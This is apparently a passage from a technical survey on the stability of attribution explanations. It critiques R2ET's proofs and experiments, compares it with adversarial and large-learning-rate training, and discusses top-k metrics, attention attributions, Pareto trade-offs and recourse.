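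The result requires all the examples to share one budget. If each of $m$ examples had its own budget of $c$, the penalty could be as large as $mc\|w\|_*$, and Xu and colleagues argue that this makes classifiers too conservative.

To adapt the theorem, Chen and colleagues replace training examples with features. The adversary perturbs the input separately for each feature's score, under a shared budget, and that feature's Hessian row replaces $w$. Unlike $w$, which is the same for all of a linear classifier's examples, the Hessian row is different for each feature.

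### What the proof needs

Chen and colleagues define $\mathcal M$ by limiting the length of the sum of the perturbations, $\|\sum\delta_{ij}\|\le\varepsilon$. The adversary could then give one pair a huge perturbation and another pair its opposite. These would cancel in the sum but could still do unlimited damage to the gaps, at least in the linearised problem. The proposition needs the kind of set that Xu and colleagues defined, which limits the sum of the lengths, $\sum\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, and the proof itself uses that kind of set.

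The proposition has one perturbation per pair of features, but its proof switches to one per feature, $\delta_i$, and studies the smallest value of $\sum_i l_iI_i(x+\delta_i)$. This changes the problem, because the two scores in a gap move under the same perturbation in the proposition but under separate ones in the proof. The amount the gap can shrink therefore depends on $H_i-H_j$ in the proposition and on individual rows $H_i$ in the proof. For the toy model with $k=1$, the gap can shrink by at most $14.1\varepsilon$ in the first case and $10\varepsilon$ in the second.

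The proof then replaces $I_i(x+\delta_i)$ with its linear approximation, $I_i(x)+H_i^\top\delta_i$. The 2022 version presents this as a Taylor approximation, but the 2024 proof writes it as an equality. For the function $(0.3-10x_3^2)x_1$ at the origin, an adversary cannot change any score under the linear approximation, but a real adversary with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the sign of the leading score.

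With these changes, the rest of the argument is short. A perturbation $\delta_i$ lowers the weighted score of feature $i$ by at most $|l_i|\,\|H_i\|\,\|\delta_i\|$. Since the lengths sum to at most $\varepsilon$, the adversary does best to spend everything on the feature with the largest $|l_i|\,\|H_i\|$. To first order,

$$\min_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i l_iI_i(x+\delta_i)=\sum_i l_iI_i(x)-\varepsilon\max_i |l_i|\,\|H_i\| .$$

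The 2024 proof uses the signed weight $l_i$ where this formula uses $|l_i|$. Lower-ranked features have negative weights, so without the absolute value they never determine the maximum when a top feature has any curvature. The adversary in the proof also moves against $H_i$ for every feature, which would reduce a lower-ranked feature's score and help the defender.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let

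$$f=0.8x_1+0.5x_2+0.1x_3+0.5x_1^2+2x_2^2$$

at the origin. The scores are $(0.8,0.5,0.1)$ as before, and the Hessian rows have lengths 1, 4 and 0. For $k=1$ the weights are $(2,-1,-1)$. With the signed weights, the maximum is 2, and a budget of 0.1 lowers the weighted sum from 1.0 to 0.8 by reducing the first score to 0.7. The ranking survives. With absolute values, the maximum is 4. The adversary raises $x_2$ by 0.1, the second score climbs to 0.9 and overtakes the first, and the weighted sum falls to 0.6.

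In the 2022 version, Chen and colleagues avoided the sign problem by using weights of $+1$ and $-1$, and noted that these differ from the weights in the loss. But with those weights, the result is no longer the sum of the gaps. In the example it is $0.8-0.5-0.1=0.2$ instead of 1.0, and adding the same constant to every score would change it.

The formula contains a maximum over the rows of the Hessian, but the R2ET loss contains the norm of the whole matrix. The 2022 version justifies the replacement by noting that one tends to zero if and only if the other does. That is true, but penalties that vanish together can still rank models differently. The norm of the whole matrix lies between the length of the longest row and $\sqrt n$ times that length, where $n$ is the number of features. For 784 features, it can be up to 28 times as large, as it is when all the entries are equal.

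The full norm also does not depend on the weights $l_i$. In the last example, the full norm and the weighted maximum are both 4. Swapping the two curvatures, so that the first score changes fastest, doubles the weighted maximum to 8 but leaves the full norm at 4.

### Separate perturbations and a single one

A real attacker submits one altered input, and the model computes every score from it. The adversary in the proof can compute the first score from one altered image and the second score from another. For a single perturbation $\delta$, the linearised change in the summed gaps is $\delta^\top\sum_i l_iH_i$, so the greatest damage is

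$$\varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_i l_iH_i\Big\|\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \varepsilon\max_i\|l_iH_i\| .$$

Neither quantity bounds the other. If two weighted rows are both $(1,0)$, a single perturbation lowers both terms and does $2\varepsilon$ of damage, while the proof's adversary has to divide its budget and does only $\varepsilon$. If the weighted rows are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the proof's adversary still does $\varepsilon$ of damage, but a single perturbation does none, because it raises one term by as much as it lowers the other.

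Both cases occur in simple models. Each row of the following table adds a different quadratic term to $2x_1+x_2$. The scores at the origin are $(2,1)$ in every row, and with $k=1$ the weights are $(1,-1)$.

| Quadratic term | Weighted Hessian rows | Damage, single perturbation | Damage, proof's adversary | $\varepsilon$ times the full Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5(x_1-x_2)^2$ | $(10,-10)$ and $(10,-10)$ | $28.3\varepsilon$ | $14.1\varepsilon$ | $20\varepsilon$ |
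| $10x_1x_2$ | $(0,10)$ and $(-10,0)$ | $14.1\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon$ |
| $5(x_1+x_2)^2$ | $(10,10)$ and $(-10,-10)$ | 0 | $14.1\varepsilon$ | $20\varepsilon$ |

R2ET gives the models in the top and bottom rows the same penalty, even though an attacker with a budget of 0.04 can swap the features in one of them and no attacker can ever swap them in the other.

The equivalence is therefore not exact, but an inequality remains. With enough weight on the Hessian term, the R2ET loss is an upper bound on the linearised adversarial objective, so a model with a low R2ET loss also has a low worst-case ranking loss to first order. How much weight is enough depends on the adversary:

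| Adversary | Greatest damage to the summed gaps | Sufficient $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ | With $n=784$, $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perturbation per pair, shared budget | $\varepsilon\max_{i\le k<j}\lVert H_i-H_j\rVert$ | $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ | $1.41\varepsilon$ |
| One perturbation per feature, shared budget | $\varepsilon\max_i\lvert l_i\rvert\,\lVert H_i\rVert$ | $\varepsilon\max(k,\,n-k)$ | $734\varepsilon$ |
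| A single perturbation | $\varepsilon\lVert\sum_i l_iH_i\rVert$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{nk(n-k)}$ | $5{,}364\varepsilon$ |

The proposition itself implies that $\lambda_2/\lambda_1=\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues sometimes set the two weights equal, which on this reading means a budget of 1. That happens to match their attack on MNIST, which in their 2023 version can take 100 steps of 0.01. But for a single perturbation, equal weights are guaranteed to cover only a budget of about 0.0002. The real coverage may be much better, since this figure is calculated for the worst possible Hessian, but the theorem does not show that it is.

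Even this inequality applies only to the sum of the gaps. In the MNIST case, a perturbation can lower the average gap by at most about $0.15\varepsilon\|H\|$, to first order, but it may lower an individual gap by $1.41\varepsilon\|H\|$. Top-k overlap depends on the individual gaps near the boundary, so a model can lose features from its top $k$ even when the average gap stays positive.

### The constrained form

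Chen and colleagues also present R2ET as a relaxation of a constrained problem, which is to minimise $L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda_2\|H\|$ subject to $l_iI_i(x)\ge G_i$ for every feature, where $G_i\ge0$ is a margin chosen in advance. Moving the constraints into the objective, with the same multiplier for all of them, gives the R2ET loss up to a constant.

They state that this problem is equivalent to minimising the prediction loss alone while requiring

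$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} l_iI_i(x+\delta_i)\ \ge\ G_i\qquad\text{for every feature } i .$$

They offer no separate proof and refer to *Robust Cost Sensitive Support Vector Machine* (2015), which contains an equivalence between robust and regularised classifiers that allows a different perturbation size for each data point. To first order, the robust constraint requires $l_iI_i(x)$ to be at least $G_i+\varepsilon|l_i|\,\|H_i\|$, so a feature with more curvature needs a larger margin. But the two problems can have different solutions. If every score is well above its required margin, the robust problem no longer penalises curvature, while the regularised problem still reduces the Hessian at some loss of accuracy.

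The constraints also require more than a stable ranking. A lower feature has a negative weight, so $l_iI_i\ge G_i\ge0$ requires its score to be zero or negative. The scores $(0.8,0.5,0.1)$ violate this for both lower features, even though the ranking is correct. For tabular data and images, Chen and colleagues use the absolute values of the gradient as scores. These are never negative, so the constraints can hold only if every feature outside the top $k$ has a score of exactly zero.

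## Tests of stability regularisers against adversarial training

In tests by Chen and colleagues, R2ET usually made the top features more stable, while adversarial training made them less stable than ordinary training did on half of the datasets. The two methods should give similar results if minimising the R2ET loss is equivalent to a kind of adversarial training. However, the tests provide little evidence about this equivalence, because their adversarial training differs from the min-max problem in the proof.

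### R2ET on eight datasets

Three of the datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) are tables of personal records with 16 to 28 features, and their models were small networks with 32 hidden units. The others are MNIST, CIFAR-10, the retinal scans of ROCT, and two collections of brain networks (ADHD and BP). For MNIST and the brain networks, the model received two inputs and predicted whether they belonged to the same class. The MNIST pairs contained only 3s and 8s. For ROCT, the attribution scored 512 neurons in a late layer instead of pixels.

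Chen and colleagues used two PGD-based attacks. The ranking attack reduces the summed gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest, and the distance attack increases the $\ell_2$ distance between the old and new saliency maps. They set $k$ to 8 for the tables and 50 elsewhere. All the models they report had similar accuracy on clean data, except the one with a Hessian penalty on BP, which was about four points less accurate.

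The table gives P@k in per cent under the ranking attack. "Softplus" is a network with no penalty that uses softplus activations instead of ReLU. "Gaps only" is R2ET without its Hessian term.

| Data | Ordinary | Adversarial | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Gaps only | R2ET | R2ET-mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
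| COMPAS | 84.2 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 56.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| ROCT | 71.9 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 59.4 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| BP | 69.4 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

The rows are not comparable with each other, because a random ranking would keep on average half of the top eight features on COMPAS, which has only 16, but about 6 per cent of the top 50 pixels on MNIST.

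On the three tabular datasets, the gap term alone raises P@k by 7 to 17 points, while the Hessian penalty alone slightly lowers it. Adding the Hessian term to the gap term lowers P@k by 5 points on Adult and 20 on Bank. The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues retrained an ordinarily trained model for up to ten epochs. P@k then reached 100, 100 and 97.8 per cent on Adult, Bank and COMPAS with the gap term alone. With full R2ET it reached 92.6, 86.2 and 85.1 per cent, almost the same as with the Hessian penalty alone (92.1, 85.2 and 85.1).

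On MNIST, either term alone is enough, and combining them scores only half a point higher than the Hessian penalty alone. On CIFAR-10, the summed gaps add almost nothing and the Hessian penalty adds 11 points, although the variant that widens only the narrowest gaps reached 77.7 without a Hessian term. ADHD is the only dataset where the two terms clearly complement each other, with each adding 13 to 15 points alone and the two together adding 26.

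Chen and colleagues recommend the gap term alone for data with few features and the full loss for data with many. They argue that important and unimportant features are easy to keep apart when there are few features, and that slowing the changes in the scores helps more when there are many. Their recommendation fits the table, but they drew it from the same eight datasets, so it still needs a test on new ones.

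R2ET's lead over the simpler methods is also smaller than it first appears. The best of its four versions beat the best other method by a statistically significant margin on Bank, CIFAR-10 and ADHD. The difference was not significant on Adult, MNIST and ROCT, and softplus was significantly better on COMPAS. On BP, the Hessian penalty scored highest, though its model was less accurate. Softplus alone beat full R2ET on all three tabular datasets.

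The results also depend on $k$. With $k=2$ on COMPAS, full R2ET kept 79 per cent of the top features, while weight decay and softplus kept all of them.

The gains do not always carry over to other attributions. Chen and colleagues trained on saliency maps and then attacked IG as well. Replacing ordinary training with R2ET raised P@k for IG from 82.8 to 90.4 on MNIST but lowered it from 71.8 to 54.0 on Adult, contrary to their summary that R2ET and its variants score highest whichever attribution is used.

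### Why adversarial training did badly

The adversarial baseline searches for the perturbation that most reduces the gaps between the top features and the rest, then trains the model to predict the correct class at the perturbed input. The perturbation is therefore chosen to disrupt the feature ranking, as in the proof's min-max problem, but the model is trained only on the prediction loss, as in ordinary adversarial training.

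In the toy model, the baseline would choose the perturbation $(0.1,-0.1)$, which swaps the two features without changing the prediction loss. The resulting example is no harder for the classifier, and the loss has no term for the swapped features.

Chen and colleagues also chose a fast method, Fast-AT, to make the comparison fair, since it takes about as long to train as R2ET. Fast-AT, which Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020, replaces the repeated steps of PGD with a single step from a random starting point. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of what a user can get for a fixed amount of computation, but a poor test of adversarial training at full strength. In the 2019 experiments on attribution penalties, adversarial training with a multi-step search raised the top-k overlap on all four datasets, including MNIST.

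No model in the R2ET tests was trained by solving the min-max problem in the proof, so the tests cannot show whether that problem and the R2ET loss produce similar models. They do show that attacking the ranking during training helps little if the loss ignores the ranking.

A cleaner way to measure the value of an attribution term is to add it to an adversarial objective and leave everything else alone. IG-SUM-NORM allows this, since it becomes adversarial training when $\beta=0$. So does a method called IGR, whose loss *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) gives as

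$$\mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss and $\tilde x$ is the perturbed input. With $\lambda=0$ this is TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that also keeps the predictions at $x$ and $\tilde x$ close. R2ET has no setting that reduces it to TRADES.

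### What a distance attack misses

Undefended models look much safer under the distance attack than under the ranking attack. The ordinary COMPAS model kept 99.7 per cent of its top features against the distance attack and 84.2 per cent against the ranking attack. For ADHD the figures were 81.1 and 45.5 per cent. An attacker who maximises distance may use the budget on changes that do not affect the top $k$, such as enlarging a score that was already the highest.

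The choice of attack can change which training method does better. On Adult, the adversarial baseline scored higher than ordinary training under the distance attack (91.4 to 87.7) but lower under the ranking attack (68.4 to 87.6).

ROCT is the exception. There, the distance attack was stronger against every model except the undefended one, and it cut full R2ET from 79.3 to 70.9 per cent. If an attacker can choose the stronger attack for each model, the undefended model keeps 71.9 per cent, all four versions of R2ET keep less, and the Hessian penalty keeps 78.0. The ranking attack minimises exactly the sum that R2ET enlarges in training, so a high score against it may partly reflect this match. Testing R2ET against an attack on the narrowest gap would help to show whether it does.

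Chen and colleagues also checked whether thickness predicts how long a model can resist an attack. For R2ET on COMPAS, they counted the attack steps until a top feature first swapped rank with a lower one. The count correlated at 0.89 with the thickness around each input and at 0.06 with the Hessian norm. Across the seven combinations of model and dataset that they plotted, the correlation with thickness ranged from 0.50 to 0.94.

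But they measured this thickness on the way to inputs that an attack had produced, which partly accounts for the high correlation. When they used Gaussian noise instead and averaged over the samples, the correlation fell to 0.31 on COMPAS and 0.11 on BP, where the Hessian norm did about as well, at 0.13. The thicknesses they report, between 0.91 and 1, also appear to use the older definition, the share of the path on which the ranking holds. The ordinary Adult model's gradients reach only about 0.14, so its thickness of 0.99 could not be an average gap. The experiment thus supports the older measure more directly than the average gap, which the R2ET loss is based on.

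### Do top-k measures overstate fragility?

Top-k overlap compares attribution maps pixel by pixel. If an attack shifts a thin vertical line of top pixels one pixel to the right, the overlap for that line drops to zero, although a reader would see almost the same map. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes attributions look more fragile than they are. They found that, under the usual measures, random noise could appear as damaging as a deliberate attack.

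Their alternative counts an original top pixel as preserved if any top pixel of the new map lies within a small window around it. They applied the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to the IG maps of ordinarily trained networks. A 3-by-3-pixel window raised the score on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST from near 40 per cent to above 90. For one flower photograph, the overlap was 14 per cent, while the score was 37 per cent with a 3-by-3 window and 62 per cent with a 5-by-5 one.

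The objection is sound, but part of the increase on the small images occurs because the window makes chance matches likely. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues used the top 100. If an attack scattered those 100 pixels over the image at random, ordinary overlap would be about 13 per cent, yet about 70 per cent of the original top pixels would still have a new top pixel in their 3-by-3 window. A score of 90 per cent therefore indicates much less stability than it seems to. The true damage probably lies between the two measures.

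The correction also applies only where neighbouring features mean nearly the same thing. An explanation that switches from income to age has changed, even if the two are adjacent columns in a table. In the R2ET tests, only MNIST and CIFAR-10 have attributions over pixels, so the results for the other six datasets are unaffected.

Kamath and colleagues also report that adversarially trained models have more robust attributions on smaller datasets, but not on larger ones. This limits how far one can generalise from the 2019 experiments, where the largest gain from adversarial training was on a small set of flower photographs.

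*Rethinking Robustness* changes the inputs rather than the way maps are compared. For each image, it trains a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic variations, to make nearby images whose score for the predicted class stays close to the original. It then measures the average $\ell_2$ distance between the attributions for these images and the attribution for the original. According to the paper, simple noise is a poor substitute because it can change the predicted label. In its example, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the label of about half of the noisy images, and changes of up to 0.06 did so for 85 per cent. An average over generated images can still miss a single damaging perturbation, so this measure is better suited to comparing attribution methods than to testing a defence against attackers.

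### The argument from large learning rates

In the newest comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues question whether stable explanations need a special training objective. They propose training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on small batches of examples, at a learning rate close to the largest at which training still works. They call this implicit curvature regularisation.

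When gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ minimises the loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, whose curvature (second derivative) is $\lambda$, each update multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda>2/\eta$, $\theta$ overshoots the minimum by more at each step and training diverges. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20, and a rate of 0.5 rules out those above 4. Researchers say that training close to this limit is at the edge of stability.

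This concerns curvature with respect to the parameters, while the stability of a saliency map depends on the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with earlier results. Let $z$ be the model's output before the softmax. For a quadratic loss, Wu and Su showed that the minima at which SGD is stable satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2\le\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

A network's sensitivity to its weights also limits its sensitivity to its input, because the same chain of derivatives runs through the layers in both cases:

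$$c(x)\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x z\|^2\le\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2 .$$

The factor $c(x)$ is a sum of one ratio per layer. Each ratio is large when the layer's input is large compared with the layer's weights and with how fast that input changes with $x$.

The model $z=abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$ and trained at $x=1$, illustrates this. The derivatives of $z$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $b$ and $a$, so stability at learning rate $\eta$ requires $a^2+b^2\le2/\eta$. The slope with respect to the input is $ab\le(a^2+b^2)/2$, so it is at most $1/\eta$. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 10 to 2.

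From these results, Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that, on average over the randomness of SGD, a higher learning rate leads to an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no greater, up to approximation. They make three assumptions:

- training is near convergence and stable, with a constant learning rate;
- the loss has second derivatives with respect to both parameters and inputs;
- $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

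They checked the last assumption on a three-layer MNIST network, where $c(x)$ did rise with the learning rate. In a similar network, attributions were already more stable at higher learning rates well before convergence, so the effect does not seem to depend on the first assumption.

The derivation has two weaknesses. One is that an upper limit can fall while the quantity below it rises. For example, with $c(x)=1$, the curvature could rise from 5 to 8 as the learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the limit falls from 20 to 10. This example satisfies the proof's assumption that the curvature gets closer to the limit as the learning rate grows, since the gap shrinks from 15 to 2.

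The other weakness is more serious for explanations, because what the argument limits is the squared slope. With two classes, let $m$ be the score of the predicted class minus that of the other, and let $p$ be the predicted probability. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute $-\log p$, whose gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla m$. Its Hessian is

$$p(1-p)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top-(1-p)\,\nabla^2 m .$$

With two classes, the first part can only stretch or shrink the saliency map, and only the second can turn it. They drop the second part because $p$ is close to 1 after training, but both parts contain the factor $1-p$, so the second need not be small compared with the first. With more than two classes, the first part can also turn the map, so the argument has some force for their ten-class experiments, but most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

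### The 2026 comparison

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, and smaller versions of both on CIFAR-10. They measured sensitivity as the largest distance an attack can create between the old and new saliency maps, minus a very small penalty for changing the predicted probabilities. Both maps are first scaled to length 1, so only their direction matters. A value of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees, and a value of 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

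Their alternatives include adversarial training, explicit curvature regularisation (their name for a penalty on the squared input gradient), and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the parameters instead of the input and minimises the highest resulting loss. They also replaced ReLU with a smoother activation, either from the start of training or only afterwards.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 ViT-Tiny |
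|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

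On Imagenette, training with a large learning rate produced explanations at least as stable as those from every other method except swapping the activations after training, which left the ResNet-50 no more accurate than guessing among ten classes. The large learning rate also came within a percentage point of the best accuracy, and each update needed the same amount of computation as in ordinary training. The gradient penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, and adversarial training and SAM each need an extra forward and backward pass per update.

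The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to the regularisers. On the ResNet-18, adversarial training produced more stable saliency maps than the large learning rate did, and the gradient penalty and SAM made them less stable than ordinary training did. For IG on the same network, sensitivity was 0.11 with ordinary training, 0.14 with the large learning rate and 0.07 with adversarial training. On Imagenette, IG sensitivity was nearly the same with the large learning rate (0.05) as with adversarial training (0.04).

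This is a weak test of adversarial training because the perturbation budget was tiny. For the ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and then attacked the explanations within a radius of 1. They also added the adversarial loss to the clean loss instead of using the adversarial loss alone. With such a small budget, the two losses are nearly equal, so their sum is close to twice the clean loss. Doubling the loss in SGD has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so some of the improvement in that row may come from a higher effective learning rate.

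The ResNet-50 in the "large" row also used a learning rate of 0.5, while all the others used 0.005. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the lower rate so that every method could train, and they report that several alternatives diverge at higher rates. Still, the comparison does not show whether adversarial training with a realistic budget and the highest learning rate at which it converges would do better than either change alone.

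The attack may also have been too weak. It took 10 steps of size 0.01, so if that is the length of each step, it could cover only a tenth of the permitted radius. In a separate test with random perturbations, the ResNet-50 trained with a large learning rate had an average sensitivity of 0.15, higher than its 0.10 under attack. With the gradient penalty, the average was 0.15 under random perturbations and 0.11 under attack. If the random perturbations had the same budget, the attack fell well short of the worst case, and the most stable models in the table may be less stable than they look. With ordinary training, however, sensitivity was higher under attack (0.61) than under random perturbations (0.23).

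### Softmax attention

Attention weights in vision transformers are another kind of attribution. In each layer, every patch of the image assigns a weight to every patch, and people often read these weights as a measure of importance. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that their method often fails for such attributions because entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, limits how much they change.

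With two patches and no restriction on the attention weights, an attack could move them from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 1.41. If the layer can produce nothing more uneven than $(0.9,0.1)$, the largest possible change is 1.13, and if it can produce only equal weights, they cannot change. Higher learning rates tend to enlarge the matrices that determine the attention weights, which permits more uneven attention and so larger changes under attack. These distances are upper limits, and a small change to the image may not be enough to reach them.

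The results for ViT-B/16 on Imagenette mostly fit the prediction. The "rollout" and "flow" attributions trace attention through successive layers. The unnormalised version replaces softmax with a function that does not force the attention weights to sum to 1.

| Attention | Training | Final layer | Rollout | Flow | Attention with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
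| | Large learning rate | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| | Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Unnormalised | Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| | Large learning rate | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

With softmax, the large learning rate roughly doubled the sensitivity of flow and nearly tripled that of rollout. Adversarial training reduced both slightly, but its attention was almost uniform across the patches, and a map that gives every patch the same weight explains very little. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate did help with softmax, cutting the sensitivity of the final layer's weights from 0.91 to 0.00, though it made rollout slightly worse.

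Removing the normalisation let the large learning rate improve three of the four attributions in the table, though adversarial training did better on all but rollout. Removing it also made some attributions much less stable to begin with. Even with the large learning rate, the final layer's weights had a sensitivity of 0.33, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary softmax transformer. Of the five activation functions that Mehrpanah and colleagues tried inside the attention layer, only GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, produced the improvement.

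## Accuracy and explanation stability as competing objectives

Training for stable explanations has two goals, accurate predictions and attributions that change little, and the best model for one may be poor for the other. Developers can use multi-objective optimisation, the study of such trade-offs, to choose between models. The theory behind R2ET also uses it to describe an attacker who can try to swap many pairs of features.

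### Weights and caps

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other available model dominates. Suppose that a developer has three models:

| Model | Error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front.

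The usual approach minimises a weighted sum, error plus $\lambda$ times instability. Model B has a lower sum than A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.67, and a lower sum than C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4, so no $\lambda$ makes B the best of the three. On a plot of error against instability, B lies above the straight line from A to C, and for any $\lambda$ at least one end of such a line has a lower sum than a point above it.

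The developer can select B by minimising the error while capping the instability at 0.35. This cap rules out A, and B has a lower error than C.

The developer could also pick A or C at random for each input. The average error would then be 0.20 and the average instability 0.30, which is better than B. But half the people would get their explanations from A, which has an instability of 0.50, so B is still the right choice if every explanation has to meet the cap.

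R2ET uses both approaches. Its training loss is a weighted sum, but Chen and colleagues set a minimum accuracy when choosing among the trained models. They discarded the models that fell below it on validation data and, of the rest, kept the one with the highest top-k overlap.

A Pareto front drawn from trained models is provisional, because a better training method can produce models that dominate those on it. In the 2026 comparison of learning rates, for example, a ResNet-50 trained with a large rate was more accurate and had more stable explanations than the ordinary one, which was therefore not on the front. We can't tell from an improvement on both objectives whether a trade-off remains among the best models.

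### When the conflict is real

If the best classifier for a task is linear, its saliency ranking is stable with no loss of accuracy. For example, the score $2x_1+x_2$ has the saliency map $(2,1)$ at every input, so its top feature never changes. Rankings from other attribution methods can still change. With integrated gradients (IG) and a baseline of zero, the features' scores are $2x_1$ and $x_2$, which swap ranks when $x_2$ passes $2x_1$.

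The gradient of $f=x_1x_2$ is $(x_2,x_1)$, so the second feature ranks higher at $(1,0.9)$ and the first ranks higher at $(0.9,1)$. Any sufficiently accurate model has to change its top feature somewhere between the two points.

A model that never changes its top feature must be wrong by at least 0.00125 somewhere on the straight line from $(0.9,1)$ to $(1,0.9)$. Along this line $x_1$ rises as fast as $x_2$ falls, so a model's output rises where the first feature has the larger slope and falls where the second does. If the top feature never changes, the output can only rise or only fall, but the product $x_1x_2$ rises from 0.9 to 0.9025 at the midpoint and then returns to 0.9.

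That error is tiny, but it grows with the square of the distance. Along the line from $(a-s,\,a+s)$ to $(a+s,\,a-s)$, the product rises by $s^2$ and then falls by the same amount, so a model with a fixed ranking must be wrong by at least $s^2/2$, which is 0.125 for $s=0.5$.

Requiring stable explanations can substantially reduce accuracy even when the perturbation budget is small. If inputs occur all along the line and each must keep its top feature under any perturbation up to the budget, nearby inputs must share a top feature because their neighbourhoods overlap. The model therefore has to keep one ranking along the whole line. The conflict disappears if the data have a gap around $x_1=x_2$ that is more than twice as wide as the budget, because the model can then switch its ranking inside the gap.

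A classifier has more freedom, since its accuracy depends only on where its decision boundary lies. But suppose the correct answer is "approve" whenever $x_1x_2>0.9$. Both $(1,0.9)$ and $(0.9,1)$ lie on the boundary, where the gradient of a smooth score is either zero or perpendicular to the boundary. If the gradients are nonzero, a classifier with the correct boundary must therefore have different top features at these two points. Away from the boundary, it can have whatever gradients make its explanations stable.

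### Recourse and stability

Some people want an explanation for recourse, which means changing the decision they received. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know what to do differently. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can be both useful for recourse and stable on every model.

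In their definition, a user with input $x$ can move up to a distance $r$, possibly with further restrictions, and is satisfied if the move brings a benefit of at least $\tau$. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever satisfactory moves exist, the attribution points in the direction of any one of them. Its length does not matter. For stability they require only that the attribution be continuous, so it has no jumps. This is weak, because a continuous attribution can still change a great deal within a small budget.

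The theorem assumes that the benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move. At least one change in output must satisfy the user, and at least one output must be unsatisfactory to a user who does not move. The inputs must also include a line segment longer than $r$ along which the user can move. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

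This can happen even with a simple model. Suppose that $f(x)=x^2$, that the user wants to raise the output by at least 1, and that $r=2$. Moving right by 2 is enough if $(x+2)^2-x^2\ge1$, which means $x\ge-0.75$. By symmetry, moving left by 2 is enough if $x\le0.75$. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75, where only a move to the left works, and positive above 0.75, where only a move to the right works. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though a satisfactory move exists.

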